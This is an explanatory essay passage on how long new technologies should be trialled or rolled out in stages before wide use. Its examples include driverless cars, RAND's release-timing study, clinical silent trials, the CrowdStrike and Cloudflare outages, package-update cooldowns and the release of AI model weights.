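The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind. If a trial records 2,000 unusual events, and 40 kinds have appeared exactly once, that chance is about 40 in 2,000, or 2 per cent. This works because an event removed from the log at random has a 2 per cent chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have been new to anyone who had seen only the rest.

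A regulator could continue a trial until the figure fell below, say, 1 in 1,000. But the estimate does not measure how dangerous the unseen events are. It also depends on how finely people sort events, since "car ahead stops" could be one kind of event or fifty. And it assumes that the mix of events stays the same, which it won't if the company moves into a new city or onto motorways. A software update can also make a familiar situation dangerous again without any new kind of event appearing in the log.

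### Does a heavy tail defeat every fixed length?

A more pessimistic view is that there are too many rare situations for any fixed trial to cover enough of them. Each is very unlikely, but together they are common, a pattern usually called a heavy tail.

A simple example shows how badly testing can go. Imagine that a machine faces:

- 10 kinds of situation that each arise once in 1,000 hours
- 100 kinds that each arise once in 10,000 hours
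- 1,000 kinds that each arise once in 100,000 hours
- 10,000 kinds that each arise once in a million hours

Each line adds one event per 100 hours, so the machine meets a rare situation every 25 hours on average. After a 10,000-hour trial, it still meets a new kind of rare situation about every 44 hours. After 100,000 hours, it does so about every 79 hours, so ten times as much testing reduces the rate of new kinds by less than half.

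Waymo's record gives this view some support. In November 2026, after far more driving than in the previous year, the company issued recalls for two more unusual conditions. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that some Waymo cars could enter closed motorway lanes and keep driving. Another car had a collision while following a police officer's directions, after something temporarily obstructed the officer.

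The school buses fit less well, because thousands of encounters a week are not rare. That fault came from a software change, and a trial of the new version during term time could have found it. The pessimistic view also assumes that new situations usually cause failures. People regularly drive through situations they have never met before, and they usually come to no harm. If a machine meets a new situation every 79 hours and handles 999 out of 1,000 of them, it will fail about once every nine years of continuous running.

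A designer can also limit the harm from the remaining failures. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, which Régnier and colleagues summarise, set requirements for a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as a controlled stop. Salako and Muhammad describe a design in which one system proposes what the car should do and another checks the proposal. If the checker rejects it, a simpler fallback takes over. The designer then does not have to foresee every unusual situation, as long as the checker detects that something is wrong and the fallback is safe.

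This makes trials more useful because any strange situation tests the checker, and engineers can trigger the fallback as often as they like. If the checker is unreliable, a regulator can restrict the system to conditions it has already handled well. California barred Waymo from its motorways in November 2026 after several of the company's cars had entered construction zones. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but the company refused.

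A fallback can also fail. The Waymo in Austin stopped correctly and asked for help, but the help it received was wrong. In San Francisco, stopping was probably safe for any one car, but many stopped cars obstructed the city during an emergency. On the 787, the failsafe mode was dangerous because four generators could enter it at once. Some systems have no safe way to stop. Shutting down the Patriot battery because its clock was unreliable would have left the barracks just as exposed.

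## Is staged expansion better than a fixed wait?

Staged expansion raises the number of units or users in steps, and the system's record at each step determines whether the next may begin. A company might put ten driverless taxis on the road, then fifty, then five hundred. Under a fixed minimum, the number stays small until the system has run for the required hours or days, however good its early record.

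The main argument against a long fixed trial is that people go on using the older system, which may be more dangerous. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars with a medical treatment that works very well. Doctors stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, because it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo. The comparison is only partly fair, because a medical trial has a comparison group and its organisers normally decide in advance what result would justify stopping, while a fleet of driverless taxis may grow without either safeguard.

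Fixed trials are also harder on small firms. The FAA estimates that a typical 150-hour programme costs $317,000, which is about $1,200 per aircraft if the maker sells 264 but $31,700 if it sells ten. A minimum set by amount of use, such as miles driven, is even harder on newcomers. Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 cars was driving two million miles a week in late 2025, so it could complete a three-million-mile trial in under two weeks. A rival with ten cars, each driving as much as one of Waymo's, would need almost nine years.

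### RAND's early and late release

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, gives the best-known estimate of the lives lost by waiting. It compares two futures for automated cars. In the first, Americans can buy the cars in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of all miles driven after 40 years. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then trust them more, and the cars reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years. By 2070, early release has saved 1.1 million lives and late release 580,000.

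Kalra and Groves's full report, *The Enemy of Good*, examined 500 futures with different assumptions and found none in which waiting for large safety gains led to fewer deaths in the long term. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because in every future the early cars started out safer than the drivers they replaced. If driving such cars saves lives on average, a delay can reduce total deaths only by making later cars much safer or more popular.

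Their result therefore depends on knowing that the cars are 10 per cent safer before they go on sale. RAND had earlier calculated that showing even equal safety takes about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety. RAND's earlier commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) went further and suggested that releasing cars slightly less safe than human drivers might save more lives overall, if their makers used the experience to improve them quickly.

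That argument also assumes that cars improve faster when more people use them. The model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Its users have to supply those figures. More driving gives engineers more faults to fix, but Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that an update can also make an experienced fleet worse.

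The length of the delay matters too. RAND's late release comes 20 years after the early one, whereas most trials last months. Suppose that cars 10 per cent safer than human drivers cover 1 per cent of miles in their first year on sale. With 37,000 road deaths a year, roughly the American figure for 2016, they would save about 37 lives. If a one-year trial removes only that first year of use, those 37 lives are the whole loss. But if it pushes back the whole programme by a year, the total saved by 2070 falls by about 27,000 lives, because the year lost is one in which the cars cover 80 per cent of miles and are 90 per cent safer.

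The figure for a real trial probably lies between these, since engineers keep learning from the trial fleet while buyers wait. RAND's point that small test fleets gather miles slowly supports larger trials as much as it supports early sale.

Two omissions favour early release. The main comparison leaves out public backlash, although Kalra said that one bad crash could "grind the industry to a halt". She thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between the two policies. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* notes that the model also leaves out hacking. This is a serious gap because one successful attack could affect thousands of cars at once. Kalra's husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

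### Confidence bootstrapping

A company that wants neither immediate release nor a 20-year wait needs to know how fast it may expand. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked this out for automated vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They asked whether the fleet will get through the next period without a mishap, since no feasible trial can show whether a car is safe enough for its whole life. A small fleet does little driving in that period, so the total risk is limited. If the period passes safely, that record is evidence that a somewhat larger amount of driving will be safe too, and the fleet may grow.

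In one of their examples, a company tests a car in simulation, in the laboratory and on closed tracks. An assessor is then 80 per cent confident that the car will cause no more than one accident per 100 million km. For a few cars that each drive 10,000 km a month, that rate is close enough to zero. The assessor wants each further step to have at least a 90 per cent chance of passing without a mishap.

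One car drives for a month without trouble. To find out how much driving this permits, the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable view consistent with the initial belief. The remaining 20 per cent of probability therefore goes to the most worrying kind of bad car, one that could easily survive the first month but would probably fail soon afterwards. Here that is a car with about one mishap every two months. The calculation then has three steps:

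1. Such a car has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving its first month, so a clean month reduces the probability that the car is bad from 20 to about 13 per cent.
2. A bad car has about a 78 per cent chance of a mishap during the next three vehicle-months.
3. The overall chance of a mishap in those three vehicle-months is 13 per cent of 78 per cent, or about 10 per cent, which is the most the assessor will accept.

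A clean record therefore permits three times as much further driving, and the fleet can grow quickly:

| Month | Cars | Clean record by the end of the month | Further driving it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 vehicle-month | 3 vehicle-months |
| 2 | 3 | 4 vehicle-months | 12 vehicle-months |
| 3 | 9 | 13 vehicle-months | 39 vehicle-months |

If the company then stops expanding at nine cars, it can run them for another 4.3 months before using up the 39 vehicle-months, and each clean month extends that limit. A single car would have needed 13 months to build the same record.

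Most of the confidence comes from the assessor's initial belief. The 13 vehicle-months amount to 130,000 km, which alone would support only a claim of less than one accident per 43,000 km or so. The first month also has no earlier record to rely on, and the risk of a mishap in that month could be as high as 20 per cent. If the assessor was wrong to start at 80 per cent, every later step is riskier than it appears.

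Bishop and colleagues calculated how strong that belief has to be. An assessor who wants 95 per cent confidence in a further period as long as the record so far must start with 82 per cent confidence. For a period a hundred times as long as the record, the assessor must start at almost 95 per cent, so the trial adds almost nothing. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent can reach 95 per cent confidence only for a period a fifth as long as the record.

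A growing fleet also uses up the permitted driving faster. In a second example, five vehicles work on a closed site such as a mine for 24 months without a mishap. The assessor began 92 per cent confident that the design had no dangerous faults, so those 120 vehicle-months support 600 more at 95 per cent confidence. Five vehicles would take ten years to use up the 600, but if a factory adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will do so in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the margin at 15 months or more, which gives people longer to notice a problem and respond.

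The method applies only if the vehicles and their operating conditions stay the same, or if engineers can show that each change leaves the vehicle at least as safe. A single test car cannot sample every region where the later fleet will drive. A single accident also invalidates the claim. This is sensible in the first few months, when an accident would be a strong sign of a bad design, but a large fleet of acceptable cars will eventually have accidents. Bishop and colleagues had not yet extended the method to allow for those accidents.

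### When harm is slow to appear and hard to undo

A crash is obvious at once, but other harms may not be recognised until the technology is in use everywhere. Gans (2024) observes that economists have usually worried that people adopt innovations too slowly, whereas those who call for a pause in AI adoption think it is happening too fast.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled an economy in which many sectors can adopt a powerful technology while society gradually learns about its risks. They found that the best adoption path is gradual and usually convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. As time passes without a disaster, a hidden danger becomes less likely, so the case for wider use grows stronger.

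An example shows why irreversible harm matters so much. Suppose 100 hospitals could each gain one unit of benefit a year from a new tool, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the tool has a hidden flaw, which would show up after a year of use. By then, the flaw would have caused 20 units of harm at each hospital using the tool, and dropping it would not undo that harm.

If all 100 hospitals adopt the tool immediately, they gain 100 units in the first year but face an expected loss of 200. If one hospital adopts it first, the expected loss is 2, and the other 99 can follow a year later if no flaw appears.

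Changing the numbers can reverse the conclusion. If dropping the tool kept the damage to 5 units per hospital, the expected loss from immediate adoption would be 50, below the gain of 100, and all the hospitals should start at once. They should also start at once if the tool replaced something dangerous enough, which is RAND's central argument about human drivers.

The better choice also depends on how people would discover the flaw. If outside researchers will find it within a year anyway, even the first hospital should wait. If the flaw appears only in use, banning the tool for a year forgoes 100 units of benefit and reveals nothing about the flaw. That favours a small early trial over a complete ban, as long as use at one hospital is enough to reveal the flaw.

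Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt the technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it causes to others, so a company's own timetable is a poor guide to the right pace. They find too that if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. These results come from a model, not from measurements of any real technology. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the conclusion in favour of slower deployment as tentative.

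### Shadow running

Shadow running can reveal some faults before anyone depends on a system. The system receives live inputs and engineers record its outputs, but nobody acts on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial.

In 2022 Jethro Kwong and colleagues described a silent trial of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants had an obstructed kidney. They scored it by how often it ranked an obstructed case above an unobstructed one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.90 during development but 0.50 in the silent trial.

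The researchers traced the drop to differences in the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format. After they corrected these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. Without the silent trial, doctors might have received useless predictions about infants.

Silent trials can also find faults in the systems that supply a model's data. In 2021, Erkin Ötleş and colleagues reported on a model that predicted infections caught in hospital. They followed it for twelve months and 26,864 hospital stays. It scored 0.767, slightly below its 0.778 on records from the previous year. Most of the gap came from differences in how the live system obtained its data, and little came from changes in patients or their care.

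There is no standard trial length. The infection model ran for a year, whereas Farah Shamout and colleagues silently tested a model for COVID-19 patients for about a month in 2020. The number of relevant cases matters more than how long the trial lasts. If a ward admits 400 patients a month and 1 in 100 develops the condition, a year provides only 48 cases.

A silent trial can record a model's wrong suggestions, but it cannot show how staff would respond to its output, because they never see it. Their response can matter as much as the model's accuracy. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced graded about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from about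 80 per cent to under half.

Staff may also work around a system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Emma Beede and colleagues studied an AI system that screened for eye disease in Thai clinics. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an immediate referral could mean a difficult journey to a distant hospital.

Engineers learn even less from shadow running about systems that act. If software in shadow mode would have turned left where the human driver went straight on, the recording can't show how the other traffic would have reacted. A system that succeeds in shadow mode therefore still needs a small live trial in which people use its output.

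### What a clean record can hide

Staged expansion works badly when harm takes longer to appear than a stage lasts. Suppose a fleet starts with one car and triples every month, and a fault shows up after six months of use. When the fault appears in the first car, 243 cars are on the road and the company is about to expand to 729. Every earlier monthly review would have shown no faults. To prevent this, each stage has to last at least as long as the slowest harm the trial is meant to catch takes to appear, so a staged plan still needs a fixed minimum wait.

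A record can also look good because it measures the wrong thing. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman imagines that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone. A regulator who looked only at total deaths would approve each expansion. Koopman therefore wants cars to meet several separate requirements, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users. Separate requirements make it harder for a good average to hide a serious problem, but they also leave less evidence for judging each one, because a small fleet may encounter very few children.

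Some risks increase with the size of the fleet. A hacker may be much more interested in attacking 100,000 cars than nine. Waymo's backlog in San Francisco formed only because so many cars sent requests for help at once. A clean record at one stage is therefore weaker evidence about the next stage than the number of vehicle-months suggests, particularly if the expansion is large.

Regulators also need an accurate record of failures when they decide on each expansion. If they rely on the company's own account, they can approve one step after another without learning of failures that should have stopped the expansion. In August 2023 California allowed the driverless-taxi company Cruise to expand its paid service in San Francisco. That October, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing later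 that month, and Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators.

### Consent and pressure

Even a small, well-monitored first stage puts people at risk who never agreed to take part, such as pedestrians crossing in front of a driverless taxi. Patients in a medical trial normally give consent, and the taxi's passengers choose to get in. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at Leeds, told the magazine Professional Engineering that he could not see how it was morally justifiable to use people as "guinea pigs" while engineers learned to make automated cars safe.

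Groves answered that early cars would make some mistakes but fewer than human drivers, so they would save lives while they improved. This is a good answer if the cars are safer and the benefits are widely shared, but a much weaker one if, as in another of Koopman's hypothetical cases, passengers become safer while the risk to pedestrians triples. Shadow running and closed tracks avoid putting the public at risk, and the American proving tests for airliners reduce that risk by keeping ordinary passengers off the aeroplane.

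The other human difficulty is pressure to move on at the end of each stage. The drawbacks of waiting are obvious, since customers are impatient and vehicles stand idle, while the harm that waiting might prevent is uncertain. British Rail gave in to this kind of pressure when it ordered diesels in bulk before its trial was over.

One defence is to decide in advance what evidence each stage requires. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, describe a German research project that did this for four new vehicles. Its five stages ran from manual driving at about 5 km/h to a public demonstration on a test track. The team agreed early in development which documents each stage would need. An outside certification agency recommended for or against each release, and a committee made the decision. Loba and colleagues report that the process improved communication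 about risk within the team, but this was a single research project, without commercial pressure to launch a product.

A fixed minimum gives stronger protection than staged expansion when managers can keep asking a committee the same question. Suppose they ask every month to expand an unsafe system, and the committee wrongly agrees 10 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 72 per cent chance that it will have approved the system within a year. Managers can ask again after each refusal, but a single approval puts the system into wide use. If a rule prevents any decision before the twelfth month, the committee has one chance to make the mistake instead of twelve, and it has a year's evidence to help it decide.

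The protection of a fixed wait is most valuable when the decision-makers would gain from expansion, outsiders cannot check their reasoning, and the harm would be hard to reverse. It is much less valuable when the new system replaces a very dangerous one and an independent body can see the full record, because more people die under the old system during the extra months and the wait prevents few bad decisions.

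A minimum also works only if the people under pressure cannot waive it. The British diesel trial was the railway's own plan, so the railway could abandon it when money ran short. An aircraft maker that runs short of money must still complete all 150 required flight hours.

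## What changes when the product is software that can be copied?

Slow production limits the damage from faults that a hardware trial misses, because the first units accumulate service time before most of the others are built. The Boeing 787's battery fault was too rare to show up in a normal trial, but it appeared when airlines had only about 50 of the aircraft.

A company can copy a finished program to millions of computers within an hour, so there may be no older copies in which a fault would show up first. This makes a minimum trial more important, because it may be the only time when few people depend on the program. But the trial also covers a much smaller share of the program's eventual use.

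### A thousand copies for 30 days

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a program for 30 days without a failure. That is 720,000 copy-hours, or 4,800 times the exposure of a 150-hour flight trial. By the 3/*T* rule, this record supports a claim that the program fails fewer than about four times per million hours.

The company then releases the program to a million computers that run it continuously. Within 43 minutes, they accumulate as many operating hours as the entire trial. If the true failure rate is at the limit, there will be about four failures an hour across all the computers, or 3,000 in the first month. That might be acceptable if a failure freezes a screen, but not if it gives a patient the wrong dose of medicine.

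To support a claim that the million copies together will fail at most once a day, the company would need 72 million copy-hours without a failure. A thousand copies would take more than eight years to accumulate them. A hundred thousand copies would take only 30 days, but the company would expose a tenth of its eventual users to an untested program.

The 720,000 hours equal 82 years of running one copy, but they all fall in the same month. A trial in June doesn't test how the software handles year-end accounts or a clock change. No copy runs for more than 30 days, so a fault like the 787's counter overflow after 248 days would remain hidden.

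The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. If a particular date or a bad file can make every copy fail at once, running 1,000 copies provides no more evidence about that kind of failure than running one. Thirty days without such a failure support only the claim that it happens less than once every ten days.

If an event crashed every copy once in 27 years, the average failure rate would be about four per million hours, the same as for the scattered failures. But all million copies would fail at the same moment, and a 30-day trial would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including that moment.

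### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty file from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported Microsoft's estimate that this was under 1 per cent of Windows devices. CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for signs of attack from inside the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system.

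Those computers did important work, though. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a congressional hearing, describes grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency call systems. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

The fault had been present since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new feature expected 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st position, so the program never looked for the missing input during testing.

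CrowdStrike sent customers the first file for this feature on 5 March and three more in April. They worked as expected, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The July file was the first to require a specific 21st value. When Falcon tried to read that value, which didn't exist, the computer crashed.

By then the feature had been in service for 136 days. If a million computers ran it throughout, they accumulated more than three billion hours. By the 3/*T* rule, that would support a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours, the target for flight-control systems. But those hours provided no evidence about how the software would handle a file that used the 21st value, just as Ariane 4's successful flights provided none about how its software would handle Ariane 5's trajectory.

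A release to a few computers would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, because the crash came the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of routine notification. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company treated files like the July one as configuration data and, according to TechTarget, sent them to all customers at the same time.

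CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others could not restart properly, and at first people had to repair them manually. It took ten days to get about 99 per cent of them back online.

The company then corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also wrote tests that put a specific value in every field. It now releases new files to successively larger groups of computers, waiting after each step to collect data. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can schedule later updates for critical machines or keep a particular version of the files. Falcon can also detect repeated crashes and put the computer into a safe mode.

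The input checks prevent a repeat of this fault. The staged release and automatic recovery are more valuable because they also limit the damage from faults nobody has thought of. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that Symantec, another security company, had already adopted staged releases and automatic recovery after crashing its customers' computers in 2007.

### Cloudflare's two outages

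Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two outages within three weeks in late 2025. The first, on 18 November, began when a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file used by the company's bot-detection system (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 features of web traffic, and the software could accept up to 200. When the faulty file exceeded that limit, the software failed.

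Cloudflare's engineers were updating the database gradually, but this did not contain the problem because the database produced a new file every five minutes and Cloudflare sent each one to its whole network. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so the network kept failing and recovering. The engineers first suspected an attack. They got most traffic flowing normally about three hours after the first errors.

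On 5 December, Cloudflare began releasing a change to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It released this main change gradually and noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. Engineers turned the tool off through a different system, which sent the instruction to every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that, according to Cloudflare (2025), had gone undetected for many years. For about 25 minutes, websites that accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors.

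The company was running two versions of its traffic-handling software at the time. The newer one, written in a different programming language, did not fail in December but had returned errors in November. The older one had kept running in November but had given every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could turn away real people. Running two versions therefore prevented a complete failure in December, but both mishandled the November file, which fits what Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs.

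Before its November 2025 outage, Cloudflare released new software in stages, first to its employees and then to a growing percentage of customers. It acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025) that it had not done the same for configuration changes, which could reach 90 per cent of its servers within seconds. It started to correct this after the outage but had not finished by December.

In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had completed the work. Most of its internal configuration changes now spread gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if it detects a problem. Software that receives a file it can't read keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare has also divided some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. It updates the least critical copies first and the most critical ones more slowly.

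CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both had sensible staged releases for their programs, but all three outages came from changes that bypassed those stages. A rule that required trials only for new program versions would not have covered any of these changes. The rule would need to apply to any change that can alter how the system behaves, including changes to data and settings.

### What happens to the evidence after an update?

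Evidence from a trial applies best to a design that stays unchanged from the trial to general use, called a frozen configuration. Most software changes often, and each update puts some of the old evidence in doubt, but a full new trial for every update would delay repairs.

Full trials can be impractical for software that is updated often. The Record reports that CrowdStrike sometimes sends out 10 to 12 threat-detection files a day. At that rate, if each file needed a 30-day trial, 300 or more would be on trial at once, and customers would get protection against new attacks a month late.

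The cost of delaying a repair depends on how bad the existing fault is and how bad a new one could be. Suppose a known fault causes ten failures a day. Engineers have a repair, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it contains a new fault, which would cause 100,000 failures on its first day in general use. The company has three options:

- If it releases the repair to everyone immediately, the expected cost is 1,000 failures.
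- If it tests the repair on a few copies for 30 days, the old fault causes about 300 failures in the meantime.
- If it releases the repair to 1 per cent of copies for a day, the old fault causes about 10 failures and the possible new one adds an expected 10.

The short staged release is by far the best option here, as long as the new fault would show up within a day. If the fault would take three weeks to appear, the one-day stage would provide almost no protection, and the 30-day trial would be better.

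Engineers could shorten the new trial if they knew how much of the old evidence still applied. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that assessors often either keep all of that evidence or discard it all. The paper proposes using conservative Bayesian inference instead. The key new input is the assessor's confidence that the system is no more likely to fail after the change than before it.

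Their example is a self-driving car that has driven through autumn and winter in one city and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of its winter driving and 9 per cent of its summer driving. The assessor is 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. He is also 90 per cent confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. He wants to support the claim that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

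With these beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones, so each is worth about an eighth of a summer scenario. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence. One reason is that the assessor allows a 10 per cent chance that the car is worse in summer. A car that was safe in winter and dangerous in summer could have the same perfect winter record as one that is safe in both seasons.

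In this example the car's software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier studies that use a vehicle's safe record from before a change as evidence about its safety afterwards. Those studies also rely on prior beliefs, such as a belief that the change was an improvement.

That belief is harder to justify for an update than for a change of season. Weather records can show that summer has fewer wet, dark evenings, but a small change to a program can have a large effect. The company's history with similar updates provides some evidence. If CrowdStrike had sent ten files a day for ten years, only one of 36,500 would have caused a disaster on this scale, and an assessor would have had good reason to expect the next file to be harmless. But losses of $5.4 billion would still average about $150,000 per file, which would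 pay for a lot of testing.

AI companies have a similar problem with checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, because a trial of one checkpoint may not apply to the next. Car regulators still lack a routine way to track safety across a series of updates. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety assessment of automated cars in use as conceptual rather than operational. The EU-funded project CERTAIN is designing a monitoring system that would use data from cars on the road, because periodic inspections were not intended for such monitoring.

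### GitHub's three-day wait

Some software developers now wait a short time by default before adopting new releases. Most programs depend on packages written by other people, and Dependabot, a tool from the code-hosting company GitHub, proposes updates to those packages. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing a routine update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Projects can choose a different delay.

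The main purpose of waiting before adopting a new version is to avoid malicious releases. In September 2025 an attacker tricked the maintainer of several popular JavaScript packages into giving up his login details, then published versions that could redirect cryptocurrency payments. Together, the packages get more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about two hours, long enough for an automatic tool to propose them to many projects.

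GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026. In several of the best-known cases, people removed the malicious version within hours, and a delay could have kept out most of the short-lived releases. Three days is therefore better justified than the 150 hours for aircraft, because someone checked how long the problem usually takes to appear.

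The review probably makes the delay look more effective than it is. Obvious attacks are likely to be overrepresented, because the review covers only attacks that people discovered and reported widely, and leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

GitHub acknowledges that the three-day delay does little against slower attacks. Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* quotes Carlin Cherry, a product manager who works on Dependabot, on dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainer and compromised build systems. An attacker who knows about the delay could also write code that does nothing until the fourth day. Hardware differs in this respect, because a faulty battery does not adjust its behaviour to the length of the trial.

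Security fixes are exempt from the delay. This makes sense because once a flaw is public, attackers can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. But CrowdStrike's July file and Cloudflare's December changes were also part of urgent security work, and a broad exemption for all security work would have let them skip the delay. GitHub's narrower exemption applies when there is a published advisory about a known flaw in a package. Even an urgent fix can usually go to a small group first, if only for ten minutes.

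The delay also depends on other people examining the new release. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described such delays as probably the best current defence, in the hope that somebody else will spot the attack. If every project waited three days and nobody inspected the package, they would all install the malicious version on the fourth day. Researchers and automated scanners can inspect a package without using it in a real product, but faults that appear only in real use can't be found until somebody uses the release.

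### What copying makes easier

Copying also makes trials much cheaper. At the FAA's estimate of roughly $1,900 an hour, 720,000 hours of test flying would cost about $1.4 billion. Running 1,000 copies of an ordinary program for a month gives the same number of hours and might cost a few thousand dollars in computing, although a trial that needs people to check every output would cost far more.

Copies of a program are also identical when they leave the company, with no equivalent of the small wing errors that made many Eclipse 500 jets roll to one side. This uniformity makes copies fail together, but it also makes a trial of one copy good evidence about another on a similar computer doing similar work.

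Engineers can also compare an old version with a new one by giving each to a random group of users over the same days. If the new version fails twice as often, the weather or the season can't explain the difference. An aircraft maker can't easily do this, because it rarely has hundreds of old and new aircraft flying the same routes at the same time.

Quick repair is perhaps the greatest advantage. Waymo finished sending corrected software to all its affected cars within two weeks of starting, and a company whose software runs on its own servers can often act within minutes. Because repairs are so easy to distribute, companies can accept a shorter trial when the likely faults are obvious and mild. They should be more careful about faults that are hard to notice, because they can't repair those until someone finds them.

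### Hosted systems and released weights

A hosted system runs on the provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can withdraw a bad version from everyone at once. When Cloudflare reversed its December change, the outage ended about a minute later. Automated alerts had led engineers to declare an incident within three minutes, but the engineers took another 21 minutes to reverse the change.

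When a fault sets off no alarm, detecting it quickly matters more than withdrawing the software quickly. A fault that causes 100 failures an hour will cause 300 if engineers notice it after three hours and about 50,000 if they notice it after three weeks, even if withdrawal takes only a minute. Withdrawal does not undo those failures, and it may cause new ones if users have come to depend on the system. Going back to an old version is safer than turning everything off.

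Providers also need to test their emergency controls. The instruction that caused Cloudflare's December outage came from a kill switch, a control meant to disable a faulty rule quickly. Engineers had used it many times, but never on that type of rule. During both outages, the company's security systems also slowed the repair by keeping some staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees took part in an emergency drill in April 2026.

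Software installed on customers' computers is harder to withdraw than software the company hosts. CrowdStrike could stop sending the bad file, but it could not remotely repair a computer that would not start. A company that releases such software should want stronger evidence before release than one that hosts it, or at least a recovery method that works when the program has failed.

A company cannot withdraw an AI model once it has published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anybody who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and make further copies. The developer can take down the original file and publish a better version, but it cannot make people delete the old one. The same is true if somebody steals the weights of a hosted model.

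The case for a trial before release is much stronger when the product can be copied. The developer of an AI model could host it first, monitor how people use it and publish the weights only after a set period. The hosted trial would still not cover every use, because people who have the weights can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and then run it in ways the developer never saw. After release, the developer also loses most of its ability to count failures or even copies, so the evidence gathered then may be too incomplete to support any claim about the failure rate.

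Released weights have one advantage for testing. A hospital that has downloaded them can keep exactly the same version for years, test it on its own patients' records and choose when to change it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change it overnight, perhaps without telling its users. But if researchers find a dangerous flaw in the released weights, each hospital has to learn about it and replace its own copy.

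## Can a trial predict how a general-purpose AI model will behave at full scale?

A trial of a general-purpose AI model can roughly predict how often common misbehaviour will occur after release, if people keep using the model in much the same way. It is much less informative about rare outputs, deliberate misuse and tasks that take longer than the trial.

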